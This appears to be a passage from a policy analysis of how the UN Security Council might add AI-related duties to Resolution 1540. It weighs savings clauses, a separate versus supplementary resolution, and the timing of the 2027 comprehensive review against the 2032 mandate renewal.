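A new text could cast doubt on existing duties even if all of its wording were strong. Suppose the Council decides in 2028 that states must punish anyone who uses AI to help a non-State actor make a chemical weapon. Resolution 1540 already requires this when the person helps knowingly, but a lawyer could argue that the Council would not have created a duty that already existed. A state that had let such a person go free in 2027 could claim that it had broken no rule at the time. The same reasoning could apply to other technologies, so that automated laboratories, for example, would also seem to need their own paragraph.

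The drafters of Resolution 1540 had a similar problem. Until mid-April 2004, their texts referred to "illicit acquisition" of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They dropped the phrase, which Datan points out would have suggested that some acquisition might be lawful. The word "henceforth", which Pakistan welcomed, could make the problem worse in an AI text by strengthening the impression that all the duties began on the day of adoption.

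The implication that the existing duties leave a gap would sometimes be correct, since a duty to make companies test their models would be new. It is a problem only where the existing duties already apply, mainly to people who help knowingly, to governments that support armed groups and to technology on a control list.

The usual remedy is a savings clause, a sentence stating that a new text leaves existing rights or duties as they were. Paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540 is one, and protects the weapons treaties. A clause for AI could read:

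> *Decides* that nothing in this resolution limits any obligation under resolution 1540 (2004) or implies that such an obligation did not already apply to the use of artificial intelligence.

The first half of the clause deals with conflicts between the two texts, so the official with the design tool could rely on it to refuse the licence. The second half deals with the implied gap by stopping governments from using the new resolution as evidence that the 2004 duties did not cover AI. It leaves open which of those duties did, so a government that thinks Resolution 1540 never covered AI could accept the clause without giving up that view.

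Such a government might still suspect a trick and ask for a matching sentence saying that nothing in the new resolution implies the old duties did apply to AI. The sponsors could safely agree, because the two sentences together would leave the legal question unchanged. However, no clause can stop a diplomat from quoting weak language in a speech or a member from blocking the Committee's work.

### Would a separate AI resolution be safer?

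A separate AI resolution would protect the Group of Experts somewhat better. It would have no reason to mention the experts unless the Council gave the follow-up work to the 1540 Committee, so states would have less reason to bargain over the experts' freedom. If the negotiations collapsed, the failure would also reflect less badly on the 1540 system, because the failed draft would be a separate one on AI.

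A separate AI resolution would do little to reduce the other risks. Weak wording on AI models could still affect how governments read "technology" in the 2004 text. Giving AI its own resolution might even strengthen the implication that Resolution 1540 does not already cover it. A separate text would therefore need the savings clause more than a supplementary one would. In either case, a member with a grievance could retaliate in the 1540 Committee.

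Demands for access might also grow. A supplementary resolution could limit the discussion to AI models that help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while a broader AI resolution would invite demands for access to advanced AI in general.

States could complain that the Council was making law whether it supplemented Resolution 1540 or adopted a separate AI resolution. Algeria accepted Resolution 1540 as something the Council did "on an exceptional basis", and a second, separate set of worldwide duties would be harder to call exceptional. The sponsors of a supplementary resolution could say that they were carrying out a decision states have lived with since 2004, and could cite paragraph 11, in which the Council announced that it might take further decisions. But Pakistan had objected to that paragraph, fearing that the Council would use it to extend the resolution beyond non-State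 actors. The sponsors would therefore have to show that duties on AI companies were still aimed at keeping weapons from non-State actors.

### When would the risk be lowest?

If the Council acted early in 2027, before the comprehensive review, it would have no deadline to meet, and the sponsors could drop a bad draft without affecting the Committee's mandate. The risk would be to the review, because all 15 members have to accept its report, and a quarrel over AI in the spring could easily continue into the autumn drafting. Members would also know very little about which AI rules states already have, so anyone who wanted to delay could reasonably propose waiting for the review.

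A modest text would be safer to adopt as part of the review. In 2016 the negotiations on the resolution were fairly straightforward because members had already settled most of the wording in the Committee's report. The Committee also had more than four years left on its mandate. In 2022 the review and the renewal finished within a day of each other, and many of the same disputes affected both. The mandate will have about five years left at the end of 2027, so the coming review looks more like 2016's.

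The disadvantage is that a sentence acceptable to all 15 members will probably be quite general. The members might agree that the Committee should consider how non-State actors use AI, but are much less likely to agree on a duty to test models. If the sponsors wanted binding duties, they would have to negotiate them separately, under the Council's own voting rule.

The 2032 renewal would be the riskiest time to add AI, because the mandate would be about to expire and the member that cared least about the Committee's survival would have the most bargaining power. If the mandate lapsed, the 2004 duties would continue, but nobody would keep the matrices or pass on requests for help. The members could delay the decision with a short extension, as they did in February 2022. A permanent mandate would have removed the deadline. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016)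 listed one among the Council's options, but in 2022 the Council chose another ten years.

Waiting until 2032 would also leave the gaps open for six more years while AI models improve. It would give governments time to try out their own rules, which could make a later text better. But the Council tends to copy its earlier wording, and much of Resolutions 2325 and 2663 came from previous resolutions. If members agreed on a sentence about AI in 2027, they could probably repeat it in 2032 without much argument, but they would probably keep any careless wording too.
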